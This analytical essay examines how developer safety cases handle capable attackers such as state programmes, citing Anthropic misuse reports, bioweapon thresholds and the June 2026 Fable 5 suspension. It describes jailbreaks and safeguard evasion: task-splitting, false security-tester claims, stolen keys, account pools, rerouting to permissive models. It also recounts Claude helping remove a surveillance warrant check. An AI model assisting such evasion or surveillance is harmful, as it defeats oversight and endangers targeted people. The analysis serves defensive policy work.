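The best-known case involves attackers near the top of the scale. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage exaggerated the number of intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

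The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. After a person chose a target, Claude mapped its network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them.

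Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person accounted for at most about 14% of the total working time. The tactical work doesn't include building the framework. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part.

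Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may not last, since Anthropic said in its announcement that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in its evaluations.

Outside experts raised several doubts:

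- Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers). Without them, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out, other organisations can't tell whether they were victims too. Klein said that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately.
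- Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard tools could have done as well.
- Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.
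- Tiffany Saade, who researches AI security at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught, when it could use a private one. She suspected that the group wanted publicity.

LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any finding is wrong. Easterly's objection matters most for a safety case, because it is about uplift. Klein gives the only figure for what the model added. He thinks the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If he is right, the group gained a great deal of labour, but that gain would count under the template only if it also moved the group up a rank.

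### Skill and risk in 832 banned accounts

One campaign is weak evidence about attackers in general, so Guru and colleagues looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and found 13,873 actions that matched entries in it.

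They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding components for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying the components would give a score of zero to someone who built a dangerous computer worm by accident, because that person lacked intent.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was no better, with a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network, was a stronger sign of risk. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and they scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

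Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than skill does. They use "orchestration" to mean linking the stages of an attack so that AI can carry them out with little human help. Their main example is the Chinese espionage group, which had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did.

The evidence that skill matters little is stronger than the evidence that orchestration matters a lot. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues couldn't measure it across all 832 accounts, and their evidence for it relies heavily on one group. Their result for lateral movement may be partly built into their scoring, which gives that activity one of the highest weights. The score measures how worrying a case of misuse is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

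The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with working inside networks those users had already entered.

If these findings hold up, a limit based on years of experience won't separate dangerous attackers from harmless ones. A developer could instead base the limit on method, by stating whether its safeguards withstand someone who has built a system that automates a whole attack. Testers could check this by building such a system themselves.

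### Criminals, students and spies in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved copying a model, concerned the more capable Fable and Mythos models. The report includes biological misuse, but most of its cases concern hacking, influence operations, surveillance, weapons software, fraud and copying. These are some of the hacking cases:

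| Attacker | Targets | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Helped to run phishing campaigns, and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
| Changsha group | About 50 organisations | Searched for software flaws and scouted foreign government networks |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Included roughly 200 customers of one software company | Found and tested stolen passwords and keys, then extracted data |
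| Lone French-speaking political hacker | 42, with access to at least 14 | Helped write an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw and build a search engine for stolen personal data |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | Scouted targets and tested flaws; the criminals' aim was access to an unreleased Claude model |

Anthropic concludes that state attackers now differ from others mainly in intent, because AI gives both the same capabilities. The table partly supports this, since one person reached 14 organisations and criminals finished some break-ins within hours. But Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so the report wouldn't show how many unskilled people tried something similar and failed. Attackers also still differ in what they can do with their access. The Russian group compromised suppliers of hotel WiFi and combined guest records with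 data from guests' devices to find Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A lone hacker might manage the technical part but would have much less use for the information.

The lone hacker's campaign also shows that a budget limit may mean little. The hacker ran it for a month on stolen API keys, codes that let software use a model at the account holder's expense. Each of the first four ranks allows an attacker up to $1,000, but someone with stolen keys can use far more computing power than that would buy. The keys also make the attacker's requests look like a legitimate customer's, which weakens safeguards that depend on identity.

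The Changsha group is hard to classify. Its reconnaissance of foreign governments and collection of military documents fit the interests of the Chinese state. But one member was looking for a job in offensive hacking, and the group's hands-on intrusions mainly targeted Chinese victims. The members could have been state employees, contractors, or students hoping to be hired. A safety case that excludes state programmes would need a rule for cases like this, but an account's requests may not contain enough information to apply it.

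Reports from other companies could help check Anthropic's. Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel WiFi, under the name CaptiveCrunch. This match supports Anthropic's account of what the Russian group did, but not its assessment of how much Claude helped.

### Governments and their own citizens

Much of the state activity in the report is surveillance rather than hacking in the usual sense. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Two Iranian units with 16 accounts used Claude to build surveillance software and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which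 they picked out 39 opposition accounts. In China, an office that monitors religious groups used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts.

In another case, a Chinese user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

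The template would miss most of these cases because it ranks attackers by their ability to break into computer systems, and a security service with access to its country's phone networks may not need to break into anything. A safety case limited to catastrophic harm would also exclude these cases, although the harm to a dissident whom the police identify this way can be severe.

A developer that looked only at formal status might also rank a group too low. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and was also developing a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The members already had the hardware and relevant expertise. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude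 what had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't identify the cell as a state programme, but it was clearly a team with expert backing.

### Companies that copy the model

The seven ranks don't include developers who distill another company's model without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually to get similar abilities at a lower cost. It is common and legitimate when the owner of the original model agrees. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude.

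Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It says Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts and made Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and built systems to extract Claude's reasoning from those exchanges. These are a company's claims about its competitors, and outsiders would need the account records to verify them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has complained of similar activity since early 2025, and that Google published its own findings earlier in 2026.

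Distillation falls between misuse of the service and theft of the weights. The company copying the model never gets the weights and may ask nothing dangerous. Yet Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can help with biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Someone could then misuse the copy without sending Anthropic a request. A misuse safety case that counts only harmful requests would miss this route, as would a theft argument that covers only the weights.

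### Who is missing from the records

All this evidence comes from users whom a developer caught, and the most careful users are the least likely to be caught. Suppose 100 criminal groups and 100 state groups misuse a model, and the developer detects 80 of the criminal groups but only 20 of the state groups. Its records would contain four criminal groups for every state group, even though equal numbers misused the model.

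There is some evidence of such gaps. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators. A developer also sees only what happens on its own service, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with any AI company. Claude helped build the Malian platform's software, for example, but local models run it.

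Saade asked why a state would use a model that exposes it. The group caught in 2025 may have wanted publicity, but the 2026 cases make that seem less likely as a general explanation. Iranian propagandists used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, and other state-linked users also tried to conceal their activity. These users probably chose Claude because it was better or more convenient than what they had. If open-weight models become good enough, states may move to them, and developers would then detect fewer state users even if misuse by states were growing.

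Records of banned users can therefore show that states use a model, but finding no states in them would be very weak evidence that none do. The records also can't provide the number of attempts per year, which a calculation like Clymer and colleagues' requires, because nobody knows what share of attempts the developer detects.

### Whether states gain little

One reason to exclude states is that they already have skilled hackers and so gain little from a model. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it excluded state programmes from its standard against theft. The recent cases support it in one respect, since the attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, that a leading intelligence service could have used without Claude.

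Klein's estimate implies that one person could do the work of ten. If a skilled hacker costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), replacing nine of them saves $1.8 million. That is less than 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion operation, so the excuse may be sound for the richest states' highest priorities. But it is 18% of the cost of a $10 million operation. Skilled people are also probably harder to find than money, and an agency could move those it no longer needs to other targets.

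The argument that states gain little from AI is much weaker for states with fewer engineers. A single consultant built Mali's platform with Claude, work that would presumably have needed a software team before. "State programme" covers both Mali's intelligence service and the leading Chinese and Russian agencies, so evidence that one of them gains little doesn't show the same for the others.

States can also do more damage with the same help. Most of the influence operations in Anthropic's report had little or no real audience, and those with the widest reach used state media such as radio and television. A lone propagandist could have generated the same text but would have had no national broadcaster to spread it.

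### Whether developers can stop states

Another reason to exclude states is that no company can stop them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. After Claude refused a Chinese police academy student, the student tried again and got a report naming ten private citizens for the police to "control". Banning the Malian consultant didn't affect the finished platform, and the Yemeni cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

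In other cases, safeguards denied attackers something they wanted. Claude refused several of the Syria recruiter's requests, including help with covert interrogation. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the developer split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The Russian-speaking criminals tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and none worked.

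The most informative example is Zhipu, another company Anthropic accuses of distillation. It tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's older models. According to Anthropic, the safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less well protected. The stronger safeguards led a well-resourced organisation to give up on Fable but did not stop it from using other models.

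The claim that nobody can stop a state is therefore too broad. A developer could make a narrower claim, for example that its safeguards keep state-backed groups from using its best model for automated attacks, and have an experienced team try to disprove it. The developer would still have to deal with stolen keys and fraudulent accounts, since states can use both.

Even if a developer truly can't stop a state from using its model, that excuse doesn't reduce the risk. Whatever the state gains is part of the residual risk, and the safety case must include an estimate of it. For the highest-ranked states, the definition that Goemans and colleagues use would set that estimate at zero before anyone had run a test.

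## New biological weapons: when experts and state programmes may gain most

In biology, Anthropic has had a separate threshold for capable attackers since March 2025, when it added CBRN-4 to its policy. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. The rewrite also left out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, explains that people who want those weapons need scarce materials more than knowledge.

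Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. By the company's own assessment, an argument about novices leaves out the attackers who account for the higher of the two risks.

### Two thresholds and two columns of safeguards

The table summarizes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

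| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the threshold if it can | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Substitute for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-resourced team could design and use a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
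| What Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| What Anthropic recommends to the whole industry | A strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model | A similar argument about "threat actors", with safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed ones would be unlikely to defeat reliably |

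Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently finished PhDs at leading universities. The specialists it would otherwise have to recruit number in the hundreds worldwide. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

This team is far more capable than the science graduate Anthropic had in mind for Claude Opus 4, and its budget would put it in the fourth tier of RAND's scale. A developer can't dismiss the threat from this team by showing that novices need weeks of guidance, because the team's members already know how to run a laboratory.

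The current threshold does not mention states, although CBRN-4 did. Anthropic still seems to have them in mind, because its risk report cites evidence that some secret weapons programmes violate international bans. Anthropic mentions "top-tier states" only under another threshold, for models that automate AI research, where it recommends an argument that covers every team of users, including teams backed by such states. It is unclear whether the "threat actors" in the new-weapons row include a leading state.

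Neither threshold covers expert teams that want a known weapon, and OpenAI's framework has the same gap. Anthropic partly addresses this by recommending that, once a model reaches the known-weapons threshold, the argument should cover all individuals and relatively small teams, whatever their training, including a virologist working alone.

### Known weapons: a conclusion wider than its evidence

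Anthropic claims in the February risk report that it meets this recommendation and has made a sufficiently strong case about "individual users and relatively small teams". But the case still starts from the 2025 assumption that *non-experts* need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A virologist stuck on one step doesn't need that much help. The conclusion may also be true of virologists, but the argument doesn't show that it is.

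Several changes since 2025 particularly affect skilled attackers, and some are reassuring. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since launching its new classifiers in May 2025. It had raised its top bounty to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were trying to earn a bounty.

But Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and other testers reported privately. It had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, one of the two main ways it might have noticed a skilled team using a private jailbreak, because the results were not actionable enough.

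Some experts don't need a jailbreak because they are exempt from the classifiers. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them too. Anthropic was also willing to serve its models without classifiers to any authorised user on the American government's secret networks. It vets the companies and, since November 2025, has granted exemptions to individual employees of large organisations rather than to whole organisations. These precautions are sensible, but people with exemptions are much more likely than the average user to have the training and equipment to misuse an answer, so the argument about small teams depends heavily on the vetting.

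### New weapons: an argument from inability

Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was too weak to help much with new weapons. This is an inability argument like the one in the cyber template. The only safeguard Anthropic listed against this threat was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. Its classifiers were aimed at known weapons, and extending them to everything a new weapon might require could have obstructed much useful medical research. Anthropic was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the harm to that research.

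The inability claim therefore has little behind it if it turns out to be wrong. These are the main tests:

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| PhD-level experts worked out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus | 5.6 critical failures on average; Anthropic counts 1.8 or more as grounds for ruling out the danger |
| PhD-level experts wrote reports on new biological workflows | Some reports concerned some reviewers, but none concerned all of them |
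| Specialists discussed weapon ideas and designs with the model for two days | They found it useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently able to produce new insights |
| The model answered questions about engineering harmless organisms | It scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| The model did six computational tasks on pathogens | It passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper threshold on three |

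The model outscored experts on questions, but experts who used it in the virus trial still made an average of 5.6 critical mistakes, three times the limit. The trial is the best evidence Anthropic offers for inability, but it has a weakness as a measure of uplift, because Anthropic's summary gives no result for experts who worked without the model. If the experts would have made nine critical mistakes without the model, it helped them considerably.

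Anthropic also states its conclusion more broadly in the summary than in the detailed discussion. In the summary, it judges that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide "uplift to already well-resourced actors", so anyone who read only that would conclude that capable groups gained nothing. In the detailed discussion, it denies only "substantial and catastrophically consequential uplift". This narrower wording fits the evidence better, because the specialists called the model a useful "force multiplier".

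Anthropic admits that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to such groups. That makes it hard to know whether the tests measured the right things, which presumably explains much of the "substantial uncertainty" in the rating.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

In studies of novices, models have helped less as the task has become more like real laboratory work:

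- **Answering questions.** Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity questions in the 2026 study that Gupta and colleagues list.
- **Writing plans.** Anthropic gave people two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. All of them still made critical errors.
- **Working in a laboratory.** In a trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

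The laboratory result is uncertain because the percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, so the result is compatible with models nearly doubling the success rate. The models also dated from mid-2025. Anthropic, which supported the trial, calls the evidence ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

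A likely reason for the pattern is that novices lack practical skill. Someone who has never grown cells may know what to do and still contaminate the cultures. Experts disagree about how much this "tacit knowledge" matters, which affects who gains most from a model. Novices should gain more if attackers mainly lack knowledge, because specialists already have it. But if attackers mainly lack skill, a model can do little for novices and may still help a skilled team that is short of time or of knowledge outside its field. In that case, poor laboratory results from novices would not show that experts gain little.

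The faults that specialists found in Opus 4.6 also matter less to experts. It invented citations, agreed too readily, was overconfident and struggled to tell promising ideas from implausible ones. A trained team can look up a citation and discard a bad idea that a novice might spend a month on. But the specialists also found that the model rarely had original ideas, which a team trying to design a new weapon would need, so on this evidence it mainly made experts faster.

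Speed alone can add a lot of risk. Suppose a team can test ten designs in a year and each has a 1% chance of working. The team's chance of at least one success is about 10%. If a model lets the team test fifteen, the chance rises to about 14%, even though the model contributes no ideas. In the earlier invented calculation with two classes of attacker, a rise of this size among expert teams accounted for 800 of the 850 added deaths.

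### The June judgement on Claude Mythos 5

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer claimed that its best model gave capable groups little help. In the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the new-weapons threshold.

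The two statements are compatible because the threshold requires more than significant uplift. The model has to substitute for a world-leading specialist, so that the team can get from designing an agent to dispersing it without recruiting one. A model that lets a team test fifteen designs instead of ten gives significant uplift, but it is below the threshold if the team still needs the specialist to turn a working design into a weapon.

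A critic could first ask when this became the test. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic revised this on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card, "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision moved the threshold in both directions:

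| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Replaces scarce, world-leading expertise |
| Damage from the weapon | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the February wording, a model that significantly uplifts well-resourced attackers seems very close to the threshold, and possibly over it, depending on whether its help extends to weapons much worse than COVID-19. The timing of the change doesn't show that Anthropic made it to avoid failing the test, and the old wording was so vague that almost any useful research assistant might have met it. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by publishing its judgement under both definitions.

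The test also misses help given to a state programme that already employs a world-leading specialist. Such a programme doesn't need a substitute, so nothing the model does for it counts, even if the model adds harm by making the specialist faster. The cyber template has the same problem with states in its top rank.

The most important objection is to the consequence of placing Mythos 5 below Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Of the company's two weapons thresholds, only this one comes with a recommended argument that explicitly covers well-resourced attackers. The weapons part of its policy therefore did not call for that argument, even though Anthropic had concluded that these attackers could gain significantly from a copy without safeguards. The main question is then whether they could get past the safeguards. Most of the published evidence on that comes from bounty hunters and other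 jailbreakers working on a fixed list of questions, not from well-funded teams of biologists.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards than this part of the policy required. These safeguards restrict a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and hostile uses.

### Five cases from working scientists

Anthropic explained the change in September 2026. Tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it had aimed its safeguards mostly at keeping novices from recreating known weapons. The evidence for its current models is "no longer certain", and the company writes that it cannot give the same assurance.

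It illustrated the problem with five cases. None involves a novice.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity, for work at a military institute | Edited research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting highly dangerous bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and write up results over several weeks | Confined the work to weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
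| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, using Opus 5 | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Venoms, for a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue and software for optimising toxins | Largely allowed it |
| Toxins, for a national research programme | Helped redesign them and write deliberately vague progress reports | Largely allowed it |

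Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* is slightly misleading because it applies to these cases a remark that Anthropic made about laboratory-style evaluations of models. Anthropic said that such evaluations provide evidence of capability but can't show that anyone would use that capability for a weapon. The cases instead are evidence that trained people with state support want these models enough to hide where they are.

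These cases are weaker evidence of uplift. Anthropic describes Claude's help with the bird flu research as primarily clerical and limited. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but the laboratory work may take years. Even so, Claude's help went beyond clerical work, because it supplied the application's central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans.

The bird flu case shows that safeguards can hinder experts. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude but could do this work only on models that Anthropic considers incapable of expert-level biology. Safeguards seem to have worked less well in the chikungunya case, where the researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the platform's operator was back within days and then changed the platform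 to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had presented it as a way to stop models refusing harmless requests.

These cases do not show how common such work is. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

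### Telling research from weapons work

A scientist who learns which gene helps a virus evade the immune system can use the result to weaken the virus for a vaccine or to strengthen it, and may send the model the same request in either case. Novices who say they want to kill people are comparatively easy to catch. Anthropic observes that openly stated malice often suggests the user isn't very sophisticated.

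The person asking a model for help may not know that the work is for a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A safeguard that screened for hostile intent would have found none in those researchers' questions.

The problem is worse because few expert users work for weapons programmes. Suppose that 10,000 trained biologists use a model and ten of them work for such programmes. A classifier that flags 90% of those ten and only 5% of the others would flag nine people from weapons programmes and about 500 legitimate scientists. Fewer than one in fifty flagged users would work for a weapons programme. A 90% detection rate is also optimistic if both groups ask the same questions.

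Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The developer would judge the person and the institution as well as the question. This vetting should work well against resellers and invented identities, which appeared in several of the cases. It would work less well against a state that places weapons research in a respected civilian institute, or whose scientists honestly describe their work as defensive. It would also burden legitimate scientists, especially those at institutions that a US company finds hard to check.

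A trusted-user programme needs its own claim about which attackers it can withstand, because a novice with a forged letterhead is much easier to stop than an intelligence service that can supply a real laboratory, publications and a director to confirm the applicant's identity by phone.

### What one company can do alone

A developer might leave states out of a safety case because a private company can't stop them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for splitting its policy into company plans and industry recommendations. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, it expected that making a model robust against misuse by states would be difficult or impossible without help, and it hoped that governments would help by the time this became necessary. By February 2026, it had decided that governments were acting too slowly to rely on.

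Security Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, even in their highest-priority operations. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic needs. RAND was writing about theft, so its judgement doesn't show that safeguards against jailbreaks must fail. It was also writing about operations that may cost up to $1 billion. The team described in the new-weapons threshold has millions of dollars, and the matching industry recommendation is roughly Level 4. Reaching Level 4 alone could be too slow or expensive for a company, but the impossibility of Level 5 isn't evidence of that.

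Anthropic's better argument is that companies face what it calls a collective action problem. Suppose that four companies have equally dangerous models, and a state programme has an independent 20% chance of getting unrestricted use of each. Its chance of getting at least one is 59%. If one company cuts the chance for its own model to 2%, the overall chance falls only to 50%. If all four do so, it falls to 8%. A single company would pay the full cost of better protection for a small reduction in risk, and might lose its place to a less careful competitor.

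The argument is much weaker when one company is ahead. If only that company has a model that can help design new weapons, the same improvement cuts the programme's chance from 20% to 2%. Anthropic promises that when it has a clear lead, it will delay developing and deploying "highly capable" models until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It defines these as models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only the new-weapons threshold would not trigger the promise, even if no competitor had anything similar. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it.

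Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, assessed Anthropic's rewritten policy for GovAI's blog, where authors give their own views. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after studying the policy. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, and its old commitment already had an escape clause in case competitors did less. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

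Their remaining concerns apply directly to defence against capable attackers. Anthropic had committed to Level 4 security for future models, which would protect the weights against theft by states, but now only recommends it. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic also sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, so outsiders have limited ways to check whether it is moving towards the recommendations.

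A company that admits it can't promise to withstand states gives customers and governments better information than one that makes the promise and breaks it. But Anthropic's plan for new weapons lists measures without specifying which attackers they should stop. Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers appear only in the recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

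## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers against hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both down worldwide.

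### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Company statement |
| By 12 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that his researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards | Press report, unnamed sources |
| 12 June | Officials tell Anthropic to take the models down that day or face a ban on foreign users | Press report, unnamed sources |
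| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the order, then disables both models for everyone | Company statement |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Official letter, quoted in the press |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | Official letter, quoted in the press |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Company statement |

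Anthropic's dates come from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The reported events come from Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*, in which a source close to Anthropic also claims that officials gave the company 90 minutes.

Some accounts date the order differently. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* puts it on a Thursday, which would be 11 June, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* implies 13 June. Anthropic published its statement on 12 June and gave the time to the minute, so that date is almost certainly right. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on the nineteenth day.

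Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The department uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban also covered foreigners living there, including those employed by Anthropic.

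### The reported triggers

The Amazon report is the better documented of two reported triggers. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic considers this minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Hindustan Times reports that independent security researchers also concluded that Amazon had not fully jailbroken the model.

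On 12 June, Anthropic first described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Anthropic says Fable 5 should block exploit development, so the bypass may have gone a little further than the "routine defensive cybersecurity work" the company described.

The second trigger has much less support. Homeland Security Newswire mentions reports that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models. If these reports are true, they would help explain why the government included Mythos 5, which Amazon's bypass did not involve. But officials may have included it simply because the two products share the same weights.

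### A limit set by effort

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models argues that Fable 5 was safe to release. Its central claim about cyberattacks is that Fable 5 gives no more help than Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that usually takes over when a classifier flags a request. The claim depends on the classifiers, because the underlying model is far more capable than Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned Firefox flaws into full working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

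Anthropic limits its claim about the classifiers by effort. It expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, whoever those experts work for, and it promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. It had the following evidence at release:

- In a public bounty programme, red-teamers made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one.
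- In a private programme, red-teamers made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded.
- The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for a component of the Chrome browser, after an average of 27 turns.
- The British AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within a few hours. In about two more days, its testers extended this to some tasks with several steps, but they could not reliably complete long ones.

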